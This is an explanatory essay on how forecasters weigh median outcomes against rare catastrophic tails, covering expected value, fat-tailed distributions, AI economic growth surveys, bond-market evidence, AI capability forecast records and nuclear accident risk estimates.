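# Tail risks and median effects in forecasting transformative technologies

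## Median, average and worst case: the basic terms

Forecasters can describe a new technology by its typical effects or by its rare, extreme ones. The two descriptions rely on different kinds of evidence and sometimes support opposite decisions about the same technology. The difference matters most for a transformative technology, which can change growth, work or security on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolution. AI is the main current case. Most of the methods and many of the disputes come from the older cases of nuclear power, particle physics and climate change.

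An invented technology is enough to fix the terms. Suppose it gains society 10 units of wealth with probability 99% and loses 2,000 units with probability 1%. Its median outcome, the one with half the probability on either side, is +10. Its expected value, or mean, is the average of all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1

So the technology nearly always pays, and on average it loses.

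If the loss is reduced from 2,000 to 500, the expected value becomes 9.9 − 5 = +4.9, but the median stays at +10, as it would even for a loss of a million. Someone who looks only at the median therefore ignores any disaster less likely than 50%, whatever its size. If the chance of the 2,000-unit loss rises to 49%, the median is still +10, while the expected value falls to −974.9.

The median also depends on how many times society uses the technology. Over 68 independent uses of the original technology, the chance of avoiding the disaster is 50.5%, and the median total is +680. With one more use, that chance falls just below half, and the median total drops to −1,320. The risk is the same for every use, but the median outcome includes a disaster only once the chance of at least one exceeds half.

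Expected value has a different weakness because it depends on a probability that may be unknown. With a loss of 2,000, the technology breaks even at a disaster probability of just under 0.5%. Its expected value is about +2 if the probability is 0.4% and −10.1 if it is 1%. Telling those two probabilities apart by experiment would take around a thousand trials, but a society cannot introduce a technology such as electricity a thousand times.

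Real hazards also show a gap between the average year and the typical one. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006), a US appeals judge and law professor, imagines that a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean one strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, although nobody dies in the median year. He concludes that sirens, broadcasts and lessons in spotting the warning signs would probably cost less than the expected losses without them. Moving people away from the coast mostly would not be worthwhile, because the yearly cost of protection must be weighed against 2,500 deaths, not 250,000. Asteroids are a more lopsided case. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's work on catastrophe, puts the expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts.

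### Quantiles, skew and fat tails

A quantile is the value with a stated share of the probability at or below it, so the median is the 50% quantile. Forecasters often give the 5% and 95% quantiles as a range. For the invented technology, both are +10 because the disaster has only a 1% probability. The disaster appears only in quantiles at 1% or lower.

A distribution is skewed when one side stretches out further than the other. Here the longer side is the left, where the losses are, and it pulls the mean below the median. The tails are the rare, extreme outcomes at either end of a distribution, and "the tail" on its own usually means the bad end. Geiger (2024) describes how statisticians of extreme values represent catastrophic risks with a strong left skew and a heavy left tail.

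The chance of an extreme loss depends heavily on how fast the tail of the distribution thins out. For example, two distributions of losses can both give about a 16% chance of a loss of at least 1 unit. One is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The other follows a power law with exponent 2, so the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size.

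| Loss of at least | Normal distribution | Power law, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16% | 16% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 4% |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 158 |
| 10 units | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 630 |

The normal distribution and the power law are hard to tell apart at 2 units, which is about the size of most losses people ordinarily experience. A loss of 10 units is practically impossible under the normal distribution but only uncommon under the power law. Under this power law, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer, whatever the starting size.

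Weitzman (2009) draws the usual distinction between fat and thin tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. A tail is fat if its probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get more extreme. Power laws have fat tails, while the normal distribution and any distribution with a fixed limit on outcomes have thin ones. The invented technology has a thin tail by this test because its losses end at 2,000, but a thin tail can still include very bad outcomes.

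An analyst can cut off a thin tail far enough out with little effect on the expected loss, but this is not generally true of a fat tail. In the power law above, losses of 10 units or more contribute a tenth of the expected loss from losses of 1 unit or more. With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss grows without limit as larger losses are included, so the distribution has no finite mean. Weitzman based a theorem about climate policy on a difficulty of this kind.

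### Expected utility

Expected value counts every unit as worth the same, to rich and poor, before a disaster and after one. Expected utility drops that assumption. It is the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, as opposed to how much money they bring. For an option A with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The function u gives the utility of each outcome. Economists usually assume that it flattens as wealth grows, and they measure the flattening with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. At γ = 1 each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, while at γ = 2 the value of extra wealth falls faster.

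Someone who owns 1,000 units would accept the milder version of the technology, which risks 500 and has an expected value of +4.9, at γ = 1 but would narrowly reject it at γ = 2. The probabilities and sums of money are the same in both cases, so people can agree completely on the facts and still disagree about a technology.

Expected utility treats a catastrophe like any other outcome, multiplying its utility by its probability, as the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk*. Cutting the risk of a given disaster from 51% to 50% is therefore worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero, though many people would pay more for the second reduction.

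### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

The arithmetic above takes the 1% as given. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between "risk", meaning chances that can be measured, and "uncertainty", meaning chances that cannot. Economists now call the unmeasurable kind Knightian uncertainty.

A gambler can work out the odds of a die from its shape, and an insurer can count how many houses burn. Knight argued that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can calculate parts of the problem but will still end up with an estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to count. People in this position judge how far to trust their own estimates and act on that judgement, but they have no objective frequency to base it on. Knight conceded that the difference between these cases is one of degree, since nothing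 is wholly unique and a loose enough idea of similarity will always yield some comparison class. This matters for new technologies because much of the argument is about which older technologies count as similar.

Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In a passage reproduced by SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum, he wrote that economists may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. He had a point, because anyone who has to choose will act as though some number were right. But that number may be poorly informed. Suppose one expert would bet as if the hypothetical technology had a 0.3% chance of causing disaster, and another as if the chance were 3%. The first calculates an expected value of about +4 and approves the technology, while the second calculates about −50 and refuses it, though neither has made an error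 of logic.

Friedman's formula also covers only events that someone has conceived of. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) extend Knight's scheme to events that nobody has conceived of, which they call "unknown unknowns". Knight implied, they note, that people facing uncertainty at least know what might happen. They object to calling unknown unknowns tail events, because an event can be in the tail only of a distribution that someone has specified. For the invented technology, this kind of ignorance would mean that the 99% and the 1% do not cover everything that can happen, and refining either figure would not fix that.

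The category of unknown unknowns is hard to apply consistently. Barth and Schreft count the COVID-19 pandemic as one, but Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for such shocks, called it a white swan, something bound to happen sooner or later. It is not obvious who must have failed to consider an event for it to count as an unknown unknown.

Stefánsson draws a similar distinction between present dangers. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. Human extinction caused by AI is a known possibility, but Stefánsson considers experts' probabilities for it to be guesses and doubts that it is prudent to base a decision on their exact values. Some decision rules, such as the precautionary principle, do not require exact probabilities, but they have problems of their own.

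### Disaster and extinction

Some disasters leave survivors who can rebuild. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, according to figures Stefánsson gives, and the world recovered. If the hypothetical technology causes a loss of 2,000 units, 200 ordinary successes make up for it. In the version that risks only 500 units, a society that takes the gamble a thousand times should expect about ten disasters and still come out some 4,900 units ahead. The average is a sensible guide there because the society survives its losses and can still benefit from later successes.

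If the 1% outcome is human extinction, there are no later rounds and no run of successes can make up for the loss. A society that keeps taking the gamble has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred uses. Putting a number on the loss is also difficult. Any finite figure in place of the 2,000 commits the analyst to a view of what all future lives are worth. An infinite figure makes every option with any chance of extinction equally and infinitely bad, so the analyst cannot rank a careful project above a reckless one.

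If extinction is assigned a finite disutility, expected utility theory implies that a project that would raise world output by 0.1% but might end humanity should go ahead, provided the probability of extinction is small enough. Stefánsson expects some readers to find this hard to accept, and replies that people cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a small risk of death for a modest gain. The analogy shows that people ordinarily accept a tiny chance of total loss for a small benefit. It is weaker as a defence of the project, because the pedestrian risks only their own life.

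### Posner's definition of catastrophe

Much of the modern discussion starts from Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner defines a catastrophe, in the wording Weitzman quotes, as an event believed to be very unlikely whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The book covers asteroids, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism, and argues that cost-benefit analysis can handle all of them even where the probabilities are little better than informed speculation. Parson was persuaded that each risk deserves more attention but found the general method thin and unevenly applied. Parson also reports that Posner set aside super-intelligent machines because they would need decades of further science to become a real danger.

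The definition excludes disasters that are likely or gradual. A disaster with a 30% chance of happening would not qualify, however many people it killed, because low probability is part of the meaning. By Parson's account, Posner thought the warming then projected for the century was too small to justify the cost of stopping it, and worried about abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

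Other writers define catastrophe differently. The philosopher Martin Peterson, as Stefánsson explains, counts any outcome below a chosen level of utility as a catastrophe. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and ranks the more concentrated one as more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths outranks one certain death. Keeney's test matches ordinary usage. Austrians called the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people, a catastrophe, but hardly anyone uses that word for a year's road deaths, which are several times as many. However, the test requires exact probabilities, so, as Stefánsson notes, it cannot be used to classify the risks from AI. In the broad sense, a catastrophe is an event with very large loss of life or wealth, and researchers choose a threshold to suit their study. Two published probabilities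 of "catastrophe" may therefore refer to quite different events.

Agreeing on these terms is easier than estimating the figures and deciding how to act on them. Where does a figure like 1% come from if the disaster has never happened, and how far can we trust the supposedly typical +10? If both numbers are roughly right, when should the rare outcome settle the decision, and how much ordinary benefit is it reasonable to give up to avoid it? How do legislators and courts use such figures, or rhetoric about them, when they have to act well before the experts agree?

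## Forecasting the typical effects of a new technology

Economists have to estimate the typical gain from AI, whereas the invented technology's gain of 10 units was assumed. They compare AI with earlier technologies, add up its savings task by task, or survey forecasters. They usually express the estimate as growth in gross domestic product (GDP) or in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

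### Comparison with earlier technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries end up using it, as happened with electricity and computers. A forecaster picks one or more of these earlier technologies, measures how long each took to raise productivity and by how much, and adjusts the figures for ways the new technology seems different.

US power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories made their big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers, as their reason for expecting very capable AI to add only modestly to growth.

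The usual comparison for the size of AI's effect is the computer boom of the late 1990s, which by one estimate added about 0.65 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth. TFP has lately grown about 1% a year, so an AI boom of the same strength would raise that to about 1.6%. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US spending on AI will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, as Duncan Weldon reports in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). That is within the range of earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies, in which investment peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

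The method uses only a handful of cases, all of them successes, because nobody calls a technology general-purpose until it has spread. Forecasters must also decide which cases count as similar, a difficulty Knight raised. A forecaster who compares AI with the personal computer gets about half a percentage point of extra growth, while one who thinks AI will automate research may doubt that any past technology is a fair comparison.

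### Adding up tasks

A task-based model starts from the work people do now. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used a standard result, Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving in cost. Acemoglu took the inputs from other researchers' work:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
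2. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In early experiments with writing and customer support, AI cut labour costs by about 27%.
4. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

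TFP would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, since the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and grade.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If firms automated all of the affected tasks instead of 23% of them, the gain would be 2.9% over the decade. If the cost saving also doubled, the gain would be nearly 0.6 points a year, almost nine times Acemoglu's figure. Neither change looks absurd for a much better AI.

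Most of the disagreement among published estimates comes from choices like these. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief got 0.25 to 0.6, partly because industries that make little use of AI hold back the total. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists earlier, higher estimates of extra annual growth, with 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs economists and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

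Acemoglu's formula takes the existing list of tasks as fixed, so it leaves out any gains from new products and scientific discoveries. It is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and its inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The 0.07 figure is a reasonable estimate of what those systems would do for the economy if they improved little, which is narrower than a forecast of what AI will do by 2034.

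### Surveys of economists and forecasters

A survey lets people combine history, models and judgement as they see fit. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the questions on average. They gave a median for each US economic measure and, for some measures, 10% and 90% quantiles. They gave separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

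| US measure | Recent figure | Economists' median, 2030 | Economists' median, 2050 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Official forecasts, about 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% and 1.6% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 62.1% |

The growth figures are five-year averages, and the recent ones cover 2021 to 2025. For the years to 2029, eight of nine government and private forecasts of GDP growth were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 33 forecasters expected growth of 2.2% for 2026.

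Karger and colleagues describe most of the economists' forecasts as close to historical trends. That is fair for the growth forecasts but less so for labour force participation. The Congressional Budget Office, which already accounts for an ageing population, expects 62.1% of adults to be in the labour force around 2050. The economists forecast 58.3%, nearly four points lower, which is a difference of about ten million people at today's population.

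The spread around the medians is wide. Pooling all the economists' distributions gives an 80% range for growth to 2030 from 0.7%, which is near-stagnation, to 4.6%, which would be a boom. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, about 3%, finished the survey, and the economists among them were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues found that reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but no reweighting can correct for any unusual interest in AI among the respondents.

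The institute's other main source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts and attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Forecasters on the site described in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect total US employment to fall about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a rise of about 3%. They expect the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%, so few workers would experience anything close to the overall 3% decline.

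### Where the median misleads

The economists gave rapid AI progress an average probability of 14%. Their unconditional forecast for growth around 2050 is 2.5%. If rapid progress happens, their median forecast is 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. At 14% probability, that extra point of growth raises the overall average by only 0.14 points, so someone who reads only the unconditional forecast would hardly notice the rapid scenario.

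Other panels expect more growth from rapid AI progress. The AI experts in the same survey gave a median forecast of 5.3%. In June and July 2026, LEAP asked experts about advanced economies as a group, which have grown about 2% a year for two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 5% growth in 2050 if progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

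Conditional figures are easy to misreport. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median date for artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defined roughly as AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. That median assumes such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore 40%, half of 80%, and the unconditional median falls some years later, between 2050 and 2065.

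Depending on how a question is worded, the answers may not be probabilities. LEAP at first reported experts' "probabilities" of slow, moderate and rapid progress, although the experts had forecast what share of the panel would later choose each description. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, and the institute revised its report.

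A median is least informative when opinion or outcomes have two peaks. Suppose 48 of 100 forecasters expect 2% growth because they think AI will stall, 48 expect 10% because they think it will automate research, and four expect 5%. The median is 5%, which only four of them expect. If three people switch from 10% to 2%, the median drops to 2%, although overall opinion has barely changed. One person's view can also have two peaks, for instance if they expect AI to bring either explosive growth or a collapse.

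Taking medians of ranges can be worse still. If one forecaster gives a range of 1% to 2% and another gives 9% to 10%, the median lower bound is 5% and the median upper bound is 6%. The combined range excludes every value either forecaster considers likely. Karger and colleagues use medians of quantiles for their main results because these may be more accurate, but they also publish pooled distributions, which preserve disagreement. The pooled distribution for rapid progress puts about 14% of the probability on a labour force below 45% of adults in 2050, far from the median of 55%.

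### What interest rates can reveal

Survey respondents lose little if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the bond market therefore contains a forecast of AI. Their argument rests on a standard equation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

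r = ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is risk aversion, and h is the hazard of extinction, meaning the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, ordinary growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%. Growth of 10% would raise the rate to 11%, and so would ordinary growth with an 8% yearly hazard of extinction. High rates could therefore point to either explosive growth or extinction, but low rates would be evidence against both.

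Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and periods and found that higher long-term real interest rates went with faster growth. Their evidence on extinction was indirect and included studies in which people who expected to die sooner, or who worried more about nuclear war, saved less. When they first published the argument in January 2023, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next 30 years.

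One objection is that investors may never have thought seriously about the question. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who has, and who disagrees with the market, can profit by borrowing cheaply now. But this trade is slow and risky, and someone who bets on extinction has to spend the winnings before it comes. Fear of AI could also push rates down, because workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more. Government deficits, ageing populations and the cost of building data centres all move rates too. Long-term real yields had risen to about 2.5% by 2025, but that rise alone does not show that investors changed their minds about AI.

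To separate AI from these other influences, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term yields fell. Under the equation above, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or of extinction around these releases, which is hard to reconcile with investors increasingly expecting transformative AI.

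Low long-term interest rates are decent evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is more likely than not, but weak evidence about smaller probabilities. Suppose investors decide there is a 14% chance that explosive growth or extinction is about to begin. In either case repayment would be worth almost nothing to them, because they would be very rich or dead, so the price of a 30-year bond falls by about 14%. That adds only half a percentage point to its annual yield, a change that a budget deficit could easily hide. At a 50% chance, the yield would rise by 2.3 points.

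### The record of capability forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities can often be checked within a year, unlike growth forecasts for 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
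| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group forecast the benchmarks well. Its members were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

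LEAP's experts were much less accurate when forecasting AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median forecast in late 2025 was a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader of the institute's report noted that this score may represent only five of 15 problems, which would make the test a coarse measure. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

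Later forecasts missed in the same direction. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast from LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market, did no better. In May 2026, their median forecast for the end of the year was between 60% and 70%, and they gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The traders' low forecast was partly excusable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and until then even a perfect mathematician might have scored below 90%.

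In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. This case alone proves little, since events with a 20% chance do happen, but several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

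Forecasters could correct for this by extrapolating faster trends, but the trends are less regular than they look. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

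Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also need to raise their growth forecasts, depending on why experts disagree. Cunningham thinks they differ mainly about how capable AI will become. If so, growth forecasts should rise a good deal. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run concerns what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better benchmark scores leave much of the question unanswered. The revenue figures fit either view. The three companies' annualised revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, far faster than even the enthusiasts expected, but was still only about 0.1% of US GDP at the end of the year.

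## Estimating rare disasters from accident records and safety models

Forecasters who underestimate the risk of a rare disaster may not find out for decades, whereas they would soon find out if they had underestimated next year's benchmark scores. Until then, each year without a disaster seems to confirm their estimate. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence those years provide about the risk.

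### What a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians treat values of p that make this chance less than 5% as ruled out. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

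In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. If a surgeon has operated on 100 patients without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The bound falls slowly. After a century without an accident, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3%, and it would take three million accident-free years to lower the bound to one in a million. The shortcut is too crude for runs shorter than about 30 years, but the exact bound can still be calculated, and after four accident-free years it is 53% a year. The bound is only an upper limit, and a century without an accident is more likely if the yearly risk is zero than if it is 3%.

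Engineers get more years of data by pooling the records of many machines. According to a letter in the journal *Inference*, the world's nuclear reactors had run for about 2,500 reactor-years when a core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. If that was the first meltdown, the record until then ruled out only rates above one per 830 reactor-years. The best-known official estimate was one per 20,000 reactor-years. A record without meltdowns could support that figure only after 60,000 reactor-years, which would take a fleet of 400 reactors 150 years. Pooling also assumes that the machines are alike and fail independently, and at Fukushima in 2011 a single tsunami led to three meltdowns.

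### Fault trees and the Rasmussen report

The estimate of one in 20,000 came from a study of how reactors might fail. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to persuade the public that reactors were safe, had the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen lead the study in 1972. His team used fault trees, a tool from the aerospace industry. An engineer starts with the accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, multiplying the probabilities of two failures if both are needed and adding them if either is enough.

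For example, suppose a core melts if two pumps both fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the total probability of a meltdown rises to about 11 in 10,000. An engineer who forgets the flood would underestimate that probability by a factor of eleven, even with the correct failure rate for each pump.

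The report came out in 1975 and met fierce criticism. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts that an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The review also objected to a summary that played down the uncertainty. The commission disavowed the summary two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The fault trees had identified real weak points, though this doesn't show that the probabilities attached to them were accurate.

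By the end of 2014 the world's reactors had run for 16,097 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, 0.8 meltdown accidents would be expected in that time, but the letter in *Inference* counts three, treating Fukushima as one. The chance of three or more at that rate is about 5%. Excluding Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Rasmussen did not study, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is just under 20%. Rasmussen's rate therefore looks too low, but these few accidents do not refute it.

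Other researchers were more critical. Rose and Sweeting (2016) put the historical rate at one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the industry's risk models with the accident record and rejected the models with very high confidence. Defenders of fault trees reply that most fault-tree studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so comparing them with a record that includes tsunamis is unfair. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that those studies do not estimate the total risk.

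### Extrapolating from past losses

Instead of imagining accidents, a statistician can fit a curve to the ones that have happened. The usual curve for large losses is a power law. The analyst picks a threshold u above which the record is fairly complete, and assumes that the share of those losses reaching at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (u/x)^α

This is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The analyst can extend the line past the largest loss on record. A standard estimate of α is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(x/u) over all of them.

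Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, applied this to civil nuclear power. They searched news reports, company filings and academic papers for accidents that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage, and found 174 with usable cost figures between 1946 and 2014. The costs, in 2013 dollars, cover property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Fukushima, at $166 billion, was nearly 60% of the total. They fitted the tail only to losses above $20 million because small accidents often go unreported.

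They found that the rate of such accidents fell after Chernobyl in 1986 to between 0.002 and 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year for the 388 reactors then running. The median loss also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the later losses had a much fatter tail, with α at about 0.55, so a loss ten times as large is only 3.5 times as rare. Under this distribution, one in 143 accidents above the threshold is at least as costly as Fukushima, and one in 500 is at least ten times as costly. No recorded accident comes near the larger size, so the second figure depends entirely on the power law holding for losses larger than any on record.

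The line may not stay straight, because the four largest radiation releases, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, cluster well above the line through the smaller ones. Sornette calls such outliers "dragon-kings", extreme events that come from a different process than smaller ones. For instance, a reactor fault might set off a cascade that operators can no longer stop. Wheatley and colleagues therefore also tried a fatter tail, with α at 0.4, for losses above $1.1 billion. The table gives the yearly chance of damage on the scale of Fukushima under each assumption, and the number of years it takes for the chance of at least one such year to reach 50%.

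| Accidents per reactor per year | Single power law: yearly chance | Years to even odds | Fatter top end: yearly chance | Years to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.54% | 128 | 0.88% | 78 |
| 0.0025 | 0.68% | 102 | 1.1% | 63 |
| 0.003 | 0.82% | 84 | 1.3% | 53 |

The 2015 draft gave a 50% chance of another Fukushima within 50 years, which is the most pessimistic estimate. The version published in 2017 gives a range of 60 to 150 years. Even that range is rough, since Wheatley and colleagues (2016) put the standard error of such estimates at about 50% in a newsletter article, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*.

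Average losses are even harder to estimate. With α below 1, the fitted distribution has an infinite average, so the analyst has to choose a largest possible loss. If that loss is the size of Fukushima's, the average is about $1.5 billion a year. It rises to about $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly, and to about $20 billion if it is a hundred times as costly. The accident record does not show which limit is right, and insurers avoid the question by capping what they will pay.

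### How far to trust the nuclear figures

The evidence for dragon-kings is limited. For radiation, Wheatley and colleagues had 15 releases, four of them in the upper cluster, and the statistical test gave p = 0.04. For costs, p was around 0.1, which most statisticians would not consider significant. Three Mile Island ranks above Fukushima on the radiation scale they used, yet it cost less than a fiftieth as much in the draft, so an extreme release does not necessarily lead to extreme costs.

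The cost estimates changed considerably between versions. Fukushima and Chernobyl together cost about two and a half times as much as all the other accidents in the draft, and nearly five times as much in the published version. Three Mile Island cost $2.8 billion in the draft, but the University of Sussex, Sovacool's employer, put it at about $10 billion when it announced the results. The fitted α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 throughout.

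The database also covers the whole fuel cycle, including mines, reprocessing plants and Rocky Flats, an American weapons factory, but the accident rate is calculated per power reactor. North America has three times Western Europe's rate of costly accidents, which could reflect better reporting as much as worse safety. Better reporting of small accidents might also explain part of the fall in the median loss after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge this. They add in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) that their forecasts assume an unchanged fleet of mostly older reactors and no benefit from reforms after Fukushima. They also left out the risks of not using nuclear power, such as air pollution from coal.

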